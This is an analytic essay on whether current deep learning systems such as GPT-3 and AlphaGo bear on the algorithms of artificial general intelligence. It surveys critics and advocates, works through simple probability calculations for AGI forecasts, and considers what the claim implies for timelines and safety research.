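# Does current deep learning have anything to do with the algorithms of artificial general intelligence?

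## The claim, its versions and the people who make it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve unfamiliar problems and complete long projects in most fields, as competent humans and groups of humans do. Some researchers hold that the best-known AI systems of the past decade have nothing to do with the algorithms an AGI would run. They usually name GPT-3, a language program from 2020, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and became famous in 2016. Others think these systems already contain a large part of what an AGI needs.

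People who deny the connection make different claims. Some are talking about two particular programs, and others about every neural network anyone could build. "Nothing to do with" can also mean several things.

### GPT-3 and AlphaGo

GPT-3 is a program that continues text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Ziegler and colleagues, 2020) gives its size as 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text, according to the AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical survey of the field. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the length of the training run as 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For any passage, GPT-3 computes a probability for each token that might come next; the software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the computation. A user can therefore set a task by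 writing the start of a document in which someone is already doing it. For example, if the document lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the most likely continuation is the French for that word. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the parameters stay fixed while it happens. GPT-2, the predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly lacked the ability. The AI Index also reports that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with the size of the model, and rose faster when the prompt held several worked examples than when it held none. GPT-3 beat programs that engineers had trained specially for some tasks, but not for others, such as the reading test SQuAD2.

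In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo contains a policy network, which proposes promising moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself, and used such games to train the value network. During a match, AlphaGo also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the policy network rates highly and scoring the resulting positions partly with the value network. DeepMind's engineers wrote this search procedure into the program, and the networks did not learn it in training. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the same point about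 AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020).

AlphaGo surprised specialists. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, recalls that Rémi Coulom, an author of Go programs, had predicted that superhuman Go was about ten years away, only two years before AlphaGo achieved it. But DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis warned in December 2018 against reading too much into board games. In remarks to VentureBeat, reproduced in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, he called games "quite easy in some ways" because their rules state exactly how one position leads to the next, while the real world has no such rules.

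### What "algorithm" and "AGI" refer to

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights make up most of the parameters. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, and it works by repeated small corrections. The engineers choose a measure of error, L, which depends on the parameters, θ. The computer works out the gradient of L, that is, how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves all of them a little in the direction that reduces it:

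θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For GPT-3, L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the training text. The value of −log p is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

Reinforcement learning applies when nobody can supply the right answer for each step. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In Go, the reward can be just +1 for winning the game or −1 for losing it. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves, then learned from wins and losses.

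The learning algorithm is the rule that changes the parameters. The trained model is the network with its parameters as they stand when training stops. An AGI algorithm here means the set of procedures for learning, inference and planning that an AGI would run, as distinct from what it has learned. GPT-3 blurs this distinction. Its learning algorithm fits in a few lines of mathematics, but its trained model can pick up a new task from three examples without the learning algorithm running. We can therefore look for an algorithm both in the rule OpenAI wrote down and in any procedures that training has produced inside the 175 billion parameters. Showing that an AGI would not use the written rule doesn't show whether it would use those procedures.

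"AGI" is harder to define. Byrnes, in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, last revised in July 2024, takes "general" in the everyday sense of "not specific". He defines an AGI as a system that can figure things out and get things done roughly as most adults can. Toddlers, chimpanzees and the language models of that date don't qualify, though he doesn't draw an exact line. In remarks quoted in Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards argues that a machine good at literally anything cannot exist, because the no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all possible tasks. Richards adds that the theorem is about every possible task. It doesn't rule out AGI as Byrnes defines it, since humans cannot do every possible task either.

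The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker would drop the concept of general intelligence, which he calls meaningless as engineers use the term (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, and concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, with no "wonder algorithm" behind them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition, but gave the example of a program that responds to any situation as Albert Einstein would, a thousand times faster. If thinking is computation, he argued, a simulation of Einstein's brain would do this, so at least one possible machine deserves to be called generally intelligent. Pinker answered that Einstein was brilliant at some things and poor at others, citing his recommendation of a world government,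 and that running a collection of mechanisms faster does not make it universally capable.

Aaronson's example seems enough to show that the question makes sense, though part of Pinker's objection stands. The example shows that a machine with human abilities is possible, but not whether one algorithm or fifty produce those abilities. If fifty do, a present system might share four of them, and its relevance would depend on how many it shares and which ones.

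A permissive definition of AGI also causes problems. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) disputed the argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford that AGI already exists. On their definition, language models are themselves AGI, so the claim that deep learning is irrelevant to AGI is false. The claim is worth arguing about only if "AGI" means something that GPT-3 was not.

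### Three scopes and three senses

The claim that current deep learning has nothing to do with the algorithms of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has nine versions. Each version covers one of three amounts of research and denies one of three things: that the research shares an algorithm with AGI, that it provides evidence about AGI's algorithms, or that it has a practical use in developing them.

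| Scope | No shared algorithm | No evidence | No practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak version:** GPT-3, AlphaGo and systems like them | An AGI would run none of their procedures | Their successes and failures tell us nothing about when or how people could build AGI | Neither the systems nor the people, chips and software around them would help anyone find or train an AGI algorithm |
| **Middle version:** all deep learning, in any form | An AGI would contain no deep network trained by gradient | The whole record of deep learning tells us nothing about AGI | No deep network, and nothing built for deep learning, would help |
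| **Strong version:** all current research, including neuroscience and AI outside deep learning | No one has yet found any of the procedures, in a program or in a brain | No present finding bears on when or how AGI could come | No present line of work would shorten the search |

Each version implies the one above it in the same column. For example, anyone who thinks all deep learning is irrelevant must also think GPT-3 is. The columns are less strictly related. A system might share no procedures with an AGI and still speed up its arrival, for instance by writing the code for the experiments that lead to it. But it is hard to imagine a system that shares some of an AGI's procedures without speeding up its arrival, since anyone who had those procedures would have a head start in building one. The claims in the right-hand column are therefore the strongest, because anyone who makes them must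 deny both the algorithmic link and every indirect benefit.

Many critics hold that enlarging today's systems without new ideas will not produce AGI. The table leaves out this opinion, the insufficiency claim, because showing that a system lacks something AGI needs does not show that nothing in the system belongs in AGI. An engine has no wheels or steering, and making it larger will not turn it into a car. But a car needs an engine, and people who make engines know a good deal that is useful to a carmaker.

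Several writers think language models could become one component of an AGI. Byrnes expects that if deep networks cannot do some things that intelligence requires, somebody will "glue together" a network with components that can. A commenter under *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* was willing to bet that the first AGI would have "a very GPT-like module" that was critical to its performance but not sufficient on its own, like the networks inside AlphaGo, which needed the structure around them. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicts that bigger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, but allows that they might end up as sub-systems in an AGI.

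### The critics

The claim in its familiar form, which names GPT-3 and AlphaGo together as irrelevant, has no known author, but its parts appeared separately. The 2018 VentureBeat article listed AlphaGo among systems that do not "scale very well", but GPT-3 did not yet exist. *AGI Progress Report* groups AlphaGo with recent language models and Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as advances from which people inferred too much. It also credits the work on Watson and AlphaGo with moving AI forward.

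Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the critic most often cited for the claim. Byrnes names him and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as prominent advocates of the opinion that today's machine learning is no more a path to AGI than climbing a tree is a path to the moon. That sounds like the middle version, but Marcus's own writing is milder. Contabilidade Financeira's *os grandes problemas do deep learning* (2019) reprints a passage of his that calls deep learning "one tool among many" and "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines", which implies that it is relevant to that challenge. In 2022 he published a much-discussed article on the obstacles facing deep learning. Two years later, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he explained that the article had been about "why scaling wouldn't be enough", which is almost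 word for word the insufficiency claim. His technical reasons are also about what is missing, since he thinks networks handle causes, abstract relations and logical inference badly.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell criticises the habit of treating each success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeats an old quip by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She belongs in the evidence column, where her position is a cautious one, because refusing to count a success as progress doesn't require believing that no component of the system will ever be useful.

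Yann LeCun's case is odder, because he is one of the founders of deep learning. In 2023 he called large language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. This is about as near as a leading researcher comes to the weak version, but it covers only half of that version, since it leaves out AlphaGo. AlphaGo's networks are convolutional, a design that LeCun did more than almost anyone to develop. His own research programme also contradicts the middle version, because the alternative he proposed in 2022 is a set of deep networks that learn to predict how the world will change. He used to compare intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning, from raw data without labels, is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. GPT-3's training on raw text fits the cake layer, and LeCun's objection is to predicting words.

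Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit computation have tended to beat methods which build in human knowledge of a subject, for example in computer Go. People who favour scaling often quote the essay, but in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Patel wrote in the interview's title that Sutton thinks such models are "a dead end". Even taken literally, that criticism would apply to GPT-3 but not to AlphaGo, which got much of its strength from the outcomes of its own games. Byrnes agrees with the essay but cautions that even if the best method for any problem is a general one that uses a lot of computation, it does not follow that every such method will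 solve every problem.

Byrnes himself separates the two systems more sharply than anyone else here. He thinks a Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, may be the wrong kind of information processing for AGI, and expects that scaling alone will "probably not" get there. He gave his detailed argument of 2020 "very low confidence", and since 2023 a notice at its head has warned readers not to assume that he still agrees with it. His later essay sorts the ingredients of brain-like AGI by where they already occur:

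- Learning algorithms and distributed representations (patterns spread over many units) occur in all of today's popular methods.
- Reinforcement learning, learning by prediction and explicit planning each occur in some of them.
- One ingredient is mostly or wholly absent: thoughts that combine immediate actions, predictions and flexible plans inside a single model of the world, one that supports reasoning about causes and about what might have been.

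On this list, both GPT-3 and AlphaGo share something with an AGI. Byrnes thinks safety work on brain-like AGI hardly overlaps with safety work on language models, but overlaps substantially with safety work on systems that use actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In such a system, one part chooses actions, another estimates their value, and a model of the environment is used for planning. AlphaGo closely resembles this design because it combines two networks with search.

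Pinker's remarks about GPT-3 concern evidence. He separates the scientific question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling is the way to better AI. He says people believe such systems bring AGI closer because they are "gobsmacked" by the output, not because they have analyzed what AGI would consist of. He admits that the networks refuted his own intuitions about what they could do. But he thinks "AGI" names nothing definite, so he cannot strictly hold that anything is irrelevant to its algorithms, and anyone who cites him for that claim credits him with a premise he rejects.

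The bluntest denial that deep learning's success counts as evidence is in *My argument against AGI*, a less well-known post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It holds that success at a human task "tells us nothing about the underlying human competence" behind it. Human language might come from a generative grammar, a system of explicit rules, even though statistical programs currently handle language better than programs that parse sentences. This is a middle-version claim in the evidence sense, and it has some force as a point about people. To apply to AGI, it needs the further premise that an AGI must do the task the way humans do. Pinker, a critic of the scaling argument, denies that premise, remarking that aeroplanes match or exceed natural flight but work differently.

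None of these critics defends the strong version. Marcus wants ideas from outside deep learning, and Byrnes expects neuroscience to supply some of the missing pieces. Aaronson comes closest when he remarks that one could consistently hold that all progress in AI so far has covered 0% of the distance, or perhaps 0.00001%, though he does not hold this view himself.

### The scaling hypothesis and Hinton's forecast

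The best-known statement of the opposite position is Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, from May 2020, the same month as GPT-3. Branwen wrote that intelligence may be "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale then out of reach. If so, AGI needs no special algorithm that deep learning lacks.

Branwen's case starts from two observations about GPT-3. Its error kept falling along the same smooth curve as smaller models' error, and in-context learning appeared although nobody had designed the network for it. He proposes that networks learn whatever is easiest. A small network with little data can rely on memorised fragments, but a large one is trained on so many sums, in so many forms, that it cannot store them all, and the simplest way left to predict the next digit is to do the arithmetic. The same pressure, applied across thousands of kinds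 of task, favours general procedures for learning new tasks, which he calls meta-learning. GPT-3 also took relatively little computation to train. It used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand million million operations a second for a day), only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games.

The smooth curve was measured from prediction error. The account of lazy networks was a conjecture, and Branwen described the underlying theory as heavily debated. His May 2022 follow-up, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, reported that "the curves have not bent". In 2020 he had answered his own caption's question of whether GPT is part of AGI: "Not the whole picture, but a big part." Even the leading advocate of scale was claiming only that GPT-3 was a component of AGI, and that claim is enough to deny that deep learning is irrelevant to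 AGI.

Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, gave the other side its slogan when he told MIT Technology Review on 20 October 2020 that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything". In the extract printed in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he adds that this will require "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", comparable to the Transformer in 2017, and a massive increase in scale. By his count, the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. One Slashdot reader complained that this amounted to saying deep learning will do everything once someone discovers how to make it do so.

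The complaint is a little unfair, since Hinton did say he expected the discoveries to be ways of getting large patterns of neural activity to carry out reasoning. He was expecting deep learning as a field to supply several ideas that GPT-3 lacked in 2020. Marcus would agree that GPT-3 lacked them, but he expects much of what is missing to come from outside neural networks.

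## How strong the claim must be to support what is inferred from it

Marcus and Hinton disagree about where the missing ideas will come from, and people often argue as if resolving that disagreement would also tell us how soon AGI could arrive. Those who think deep learning has nothing to do with AGI's algorithms usually conclude at least one of four things: AGI is far off, recent progress is no reason to change a forecast, safety research on today's systems is wasted, or nobody needs to prepare yet. All four conclusions depend on premises about something other than deep learning.

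### "AGI is far off"

Suppose that no procedure in any deep network would appear in an AGI. This is the middle version of the claim in its shared-algorithm sense, and it goes further than most critics do, but it leaves open when AGI will arrive. A neuroscientist might work out how the cortex learns, or someone in another branch of AI might find a good algorithm that owes nothing to neural networks, and we can't predict from GPT-3 when either would happen. To conclude that AGI is far off, a sceptic must also assume that no other line of research will succeed soon. Only the strong version comes close to implying this, and it falls slightly short because it describes only what researchers have found so far, and someone could find the rest next year.

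A short calculation keeps the two beliefs apart. Let q be a person's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that deep learning is irrelevant to AGI algorithms. Let a be the chance of AGI within 20 years if deep learning is relevant, and b the chance if it is irrelevant. The overall chance is then

P = (1 − q)a + qb

The numbers below are illustrations, with a fixed at 0.6.

| Credence that deep learning is irrelevant (q) | P if b = 0.02 | P if b = 0.1 | P if b = 0.3 |
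|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A sceptic who is 80% sure that deep learning is irrelevant, and who sets b at 0.1, should still give AGI a 20% chance within 20 years. Greater certainty about deep learning can't bring that figure down to 5%, because P never falls below b. With b = 0.02 it is possible, but q must then be about 0.95. (Solving the equation for q gives (a − P)/(a − b), which is 0.55/0.58.)

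The surer somebody is that deep learning is irrelevant, the more their forecast depends on b. At q = 0.8, raising b by 0.1 raises P by 0.08, while raising a by 0.1 raises P by 0.02. Since b is a judgement about neuroscience and the rest of AI, an essay that lists the failings of language models may be right about all of them and still give no reason to set b at 0.02 rather than 0.3.

The claim that present methods are not enough affects a different term, a, which is the probability of AGI within 20 years if deep learning is relevant. Suppose someone puts that probability at 90% if present methods are enough and 40% if new ideas are also needed. If they think there is a 40% chance that present methods are enough, given that deep learning is relevant, then a = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Proof that present methods are not enough would lower a to 0.4. It would not lower a to b, the probability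 if deep learning is irrelevant, because deep learning would still be part of what AGI requires.

### The case for a low b

The sceptic's best argument is that researchers have tried for decades to build general intelligence without success, and nobody has a candidate algorithm from outside deep learning that only needs to be engineered. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a brain-like algorithm, yet he concedes much of this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The human cortex, he writes, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories disagree about what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models with no practical use. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation that reasons and invents as people do, but decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced such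 a simulation.

The sceptic can also argue that an algorithm worth so much money should already have attracted somebody able to find it. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies seldom arrive suddenly, years after they first became possible, but he lists a few that did: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework, and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. They give little reason to expect that somebody will find this one soon, since an idea that has stayed hidden for fifty years might well stay hidden for another twenty.

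Byrnes relies more on the brain, whose design must be simple enough to fit in the genome and changed fairly little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. People invented farming, computers and rockets with that one design. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which present systems lack. If he is right, somebody could find it in one discovery, and failures up to the day before would look just like today's. But the brain proves only that such an algorithm exists. Byrnes's guess for AGI is "probably 5–25 years", and he adds that nobody really knows.

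Past failure is also weaker evidence if the experiments that might have worked needed more computing power than anyone could then afford. The sceptic can reply that many people began to expect AGI soon because language models did so well, so if those models do not lead to AGI, part of the reason for the short forecasts is gone. The sceptic can also point out that neuroscience is an old field.

### The debate over "New Paradigms Won't Save You"

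In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the same inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He addresses people who believe that large language models (LLMs) can never be AGI, that AGI therefore needs a "new paradigm", and that it is therefore too distant to worry about. Alexander accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument and rejects the third. He says the length of the wait depends on how new the paradigm must be.

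Alexander treats the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks appearing in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the Transformer in 2017. If AGI needs a different branch, the question is how far back that branch splits off. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. As Alexander reads them, LeCun would place the split at the Transformer, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

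To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The Transformer appeared nine years before his post, so he expects another advance of that size to take nine more years. He expects an advance as large as deep learning to take sixteen. He gives a 25% chance that the first comes within three years and the same chance that the second comes within five. These figures follow from a common form of the rule, in which the chance of another advance within t years is t/(T + t) if T years have passed since the last one of the same size. For the Transformer, that is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%.

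The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AGI is one advance away. Alexander states this assumption because he is addressing people who think AGI needs one more shift as big as the LLM or deep learning. A more pessimistic sceptic could think it needs several. Suppose, for example, that advances as large as deep learning come at random, on average once every 16 years. The chance of at least one in the next 20 years is then about 71%. The chance of at least three is 13%, of at least four 4%, and of at least five 1%. Someone who sets b at 0.02 is in effect assuming that four or five such advances remain. They could defend that view, but they would have to say what the advances are, or at least why so many are needed.

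Applying the same rule to the record of failure doesn't give a b that low. If we count about 70 years of attempts to build a thinking machine, the chance of success in the next 20 is 20/(70 + 20), or 22%. For the chance to be 2%, the attempts would have to have failed for 980 years. The rule is crude because it uses only elapsed time, and it would give the same 22% to inventors who had spent 70 years on a perpetual-motion machine. But physics rules out that machine, while the existence of brains shows that physics allows general intelligence.

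Alexander considers the objection that easy discoveries come first, so the gaps between advances should lengthen. He answers that as fields age they tend to gain researchers, which keeps the gaps roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers faster than any science before it. He also expects laboratories to scale up a new algorithm quickly, because they already own the computers.

The last part of Alexander's argument is weaker. He says that companies have no reason to take risks on new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion in which the laboratories try the proposals they already "have lying around", after which progress resumes from the same point at the same rate. He concludes that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI even if LLMs never become AGI. But this assumes that one of the proposals will work,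 which the sceptic doubts. Byrnes would reject the extrapolation for another reason. He points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that different learning algorithms turn computation into performance at different rates, and he expects the curves for LLMs to be no help in predicting the progress of a very different algorithm. Both writers deny that AGI must be far off if LLMs cannot reach it, but they disagree about whether the progress of LLMs helps to predict when AGI will arrive.

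Some of Alexander's readers doubted that AGI was the right thing to forecast. They argued that a system that can replace most office workers would transform society even if it failed at a few odd tasks. Others answered that if such a system still needed people to teach it new work, it could not improve itself without them, and that this would matter a great deal. One sceptic complained that believers seldom compare their forecasts with the many failed predictions of the past or explain why theirs should do better. That is a fair complaint about anyone who confidently names a date, and equally about anyone who is confident that b is 2%.

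### Networks joined to other components

The calculation so far treats deep learning as either relevant or not, but an AGI might combine deep learning with other methods. Byrnes predicts that somebody will join deep networks to components with the abilities they lack. He does so in the July 2024 revision of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, in response to the opinion that "today's ML research is not a path to AGI" (ML is machine learning). People could then have what he calls a "pointless semantic debate" about whether the result still counts as AGI of today's kind.

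AlphaGo, which combines learned networks with hand-written search, already illustrates this hybrid objection. Byrnes gives an older example. Someone in 1870 could have guessed that future flying machines would resemble birds, airships, or neither, and each guess would have been partly right. The Wright brothers took a lot from large soaring birds but left out the flapping, used propellers like those on airships, and added ideas of their own. An expert who had shown in 1870 that airships could never become fast aeroplanes would have been correct, but wrong to call propellers irrelevant.

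The objection works only if somebody has a component with the missing ability and that component can use what the network has learned. Both conditions held in Go, because tree search already existed and the rules specified exactly which position each move would produce. A planner attached to a language model has no such rules for running a company. It would have to rely on the network's predictions of what happens next, and if those are the problem, searching through more of them may not help. Similarly, the ingredient of brain-like AGI that Byrnes finds mostly missing, thoughts that combine actions, predictions and plans, may be impossible to add as a separate part. A network could also have a trivial role, such as turning speech into text for a system that did all its thinking in some other way. That system would strictly refute the middle version, even though deep learning would not be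 important to it.

A forecast depends on how likely each kind of system is, whatever we call it. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would rely almost entirely on deep learning with probability 0.2, on a hybrid with probability 0.3, and on algorithms that have nothing in common with deep learning with probability 0.5. If the chances of AGI within 20 years in these cases are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the overall chance is 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.26. A sceptic who counts hybrids as a defeat for deep learning can put the probability that deep learning is irrelevant at 0.8, but the chance of AGI in that case then rises from 0.1 to 0.175, because it includes the hybrids. Someone who counts hybrids as a success puts the probability of irrelevance at 0.5, and the chance of AGI if deep learning is relevant is then 0.42. Both get 0.26 overall. It would be a mistake to include hybrids when setting the probability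 that deep learning is irrelevant, but leave them out when estimating the chance of AGI in that case.

In a June 2026 revision, Byrnes narrowed his claim to LLMs and declined to judge "today's ML research" as a whole. The change fits his 2024 description of today's popular algorithms as a "big tent" with many different things in it. It also moves him further from the middle version.

He has not softened his view of LLMs themselves. In 2025 he wrote that he did not expect them to scale to superintelligence with any kind of data, training or added software, "not soon, not ever", though he allowed that he could be wrong. In a June 2026 note at the top of his 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regrets having used the word "plateau" for this opinion. He explains that chess programs get better every year and nobody expects them to take over the world. LLMs might likewise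 keep improving at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. Better LLMs would therefore not refute him unless they succeeded at something he says they never will. His example is starting a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

### "Recent progress is no reason to change a forecast"

To support this conclusion, the claim must mean that deep learning provides no evidence, and it must cover all the progress in question. Someone impressed by AlphaGo and GPT-3 together needs at least the weak version to be false in the evidential sense. Someone who wants to dismiss the whole record of deep learning needs the middle version to be true in that sense. A claim only that the systems share no algorithm with AGI is not enough, because progress can change a forecast in other ways.

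One way an observation can change the forecast P is by changing q, the probability that deep learning is irrelevant to AGI. An observation counts against a hypothesis if it was less likely under that hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose a sceptic starts with q = 0.8, then sees a deep network do something three times as likely if deep learning is relevant to AGI as it would be otherwise. The odds in favour of irrelevance fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, which makes q about 0.57. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, P rises from 0.20 to about 0.31. The forecast would stay the same only if the sceptic was already certain or the result was equally likely either way.

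A person who always thought that fast search and good pattern recognition would be enough to win at Go, and that neither has much to do with general intelligence, can watch Lee Sedol lose without changing their mind. But a person who said that no neural network would write coherent paragraphs has reason to reconsider when one does. Pinker admits he was surprised in this way, so he can't treat all of the networks' successes as uninformative.

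Other people's opinions can be evidence too. In a reply to a reader of his 2023 essay, Byrnes wrote that GPT's abilities had moved him less than learning that reasonable friends, who had spent far more time with LLMs than he had, thought the technology was quickly approaching a turning point. He kept his own theory but gave their belief some weight.

Progress in deep learning can also change b, though it is hard to say in which direction. It brings money, students and computers into AI, and some of these will end up going to other approaches. But it can also draw resources away from those approaches. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm to struggle to attract attention and income until it does things that LLMs cannot, which is hard because LLMs can do a lot.

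If the successes of language models have no bearing on when AGI will come, their failures have none either. People who deny that deep learning provides evidence therefore have to give up some of their own favourite arguments, such as citing a chatbot's mistakes in arithmetic to show that AGI is decades away. Such mistakes could show at most that one approach won't produce AGI.

### "Safety research on today's systems is wasted"

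How strong the claim must be to dismiss safety research depends on which systems the research studies. Dismissing work on LLMs requires only half of the weak version, while dismissing all safety work on neural networks requires the middle version. In either case, the claim must rule out practical help as well as a shared algorithm, because a method developed on one system may work on another. The conclusion also requires that today's systems can do no harm worth preventing, since preventing such harm would justify safety research even if no AGI ever resembled them.

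Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between safety work on LLMs and on brain-like AGI, but he does not conclude that the work on LLMs is wasted. He calls the problems of the world before AGI "lesser", but wishes luck to the researchers working on them and says he doesn't want to discourage anyone from planning for the possibility that he is wrong about LLMs. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* he divides possible AGIs into brain-like systems, systems like today's deep networks, and everything else, and thinks all three are likely enough to deserve safety research.

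The formula supports him more strongly than one might expect. Take the sceptic who is 80% sure that deep learning is irrelevant (q = 0.8), and who puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 60% if it is relevant (a = 0.6) and 10% if it isn't (b = 0.1). The total chance of AGI within 20 years is then 0.20, of which 0.12 comes from the case where deep learning is relevant. So if AGI does arrive in that time, there is a 60% chance that deep learning had something to do with it. With b = 0.02 the figure is 88%. Confidence that other routes are slow makes research on deep learning more valuable to anyone who wants to be ready for an early AGI, because an early AGI would then almost have to come from deep learning. A sceptic who sets b low to argue that AGI is far off can't easily also argue that safety researchers are studying the wrong systems.

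The claim gives a reason to move some effort elsewhere. *Position Paper* (2025), on what people should expect of AGI agents, argues that expectations about safety should draw much more on animal and human intelligence, the only general intelligence that exists. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like algorithms for a similar reason. He also doubts that much of the discussion specific to LLMs, such as the theory that they "simulate" characters, would apply to even moderately different systems. These arguments are about how to divide the work, and q would have to be almost exactly 1 to show that research on present systems is worth nothing.

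### "Nobody need prepare yet"

This conclusion requires everything that "AGI is far off" requires. It also assumes that preparation will take less time than remains before AGI, and that people will be able to tell when to start.

Byrnes accepts the claim about LLMs but completely rejects the conclusion. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he argues that people who share his opinion of LLMs could be fairly sure that world-changing AI would not arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024, but should be increasingly uncertain about later years. AI had changed enormously over the previous 10 or 20 years, and he thought another 10 or 20 would be more than enough for somebody to invent, refine and scale up techniques that did not yet exist. He writes that he would worry slightly less if he thought LLMs could become AGI, because he expects AGI built with other techniques to be more dangerous.

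Byrnes gives two examples of writers who move too quickly from doubts about LLMs to conclusions about the danger of AI. Venkatesh Rao argued that a language model trained on internet text could not become a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body might, and treated this as refuting the worry about AI. Byrnes answers that people would then build AIs with robot bodies, so we should ask whether those would be dangerous. Sarah Constantin called an essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*, but agrees in it that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that preventing this is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disagrees only about whether AGI will arrive soon and by scaling up LLMs. Byrnes thinks she should have chosen another title. Her reasons might justify less urgency, but they don't reduce the danger.

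Byrnes says nobody knows how long preparation will take, because nobody yet knows how to make an AGI reliably try to do what its makers want. He adds that experts can need decades to agree even on a correct argument, as they did over evolution and plate tectonics, and that researchers choosing what to work on today are already influencing which kind of AGI comes first. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if aliens announced that they would land in 50 years, few people would think it sensible to wait 49 before preparing. The analogy assumes that the aliens are certain to come, which a sceptic about AGI need not grant. In another discussion, someone pointed out to Byrnes that AI has stagnated for as long as 30 years before, and that nothing guarantees recent progress will continue. He agreed that there is no guarantee, but said that requiring one sets the wrong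 threshold. People prepare for floods and fires that will probably never reach them, and a 20% chance of AGI in 20 years, or a 5% chance, could justify a good deal of work if the possible harm is great. It would not justify living as if AGI were certain, which some of Alexander's readers accused their opponents of doing.

The premise about knowing when to start fits badly with the claim that deep learning is unrelated to AGI. If AGI comes from deep learning, the public can watch the systems improve and has some chance of noticing when they become dangerous. But the state of chatbots gives no warning of AGI that comes from an unrelated algorithm. Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to look unimpressive until two years or less before it surpasses people, and concludes that safety researchers must finish much of their work while it still seems irrelevant. Few researchers expect so sudden a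 change, but even if it is slower, a sceptic who thinks present systems provide no evidence about AGI can't rely on them for warning.

The claim could still affect what people prepare for. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause in training the largest models. Byrnes guessed that this would probably help if AGI was going to be a scaled-up LLM, and would probably backfire if it was going to be something very different. Researchers who could not make their models larger would put more effort into finding better algorithms, which he thinks are the main thing still missing for AGI. He wants AGI to come later in either case, and suggests asking researchers not to publish ideas that would bring it closer, though he doubts that this would gain much time.

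## Arguments from theory against deep learning as a route to AGI

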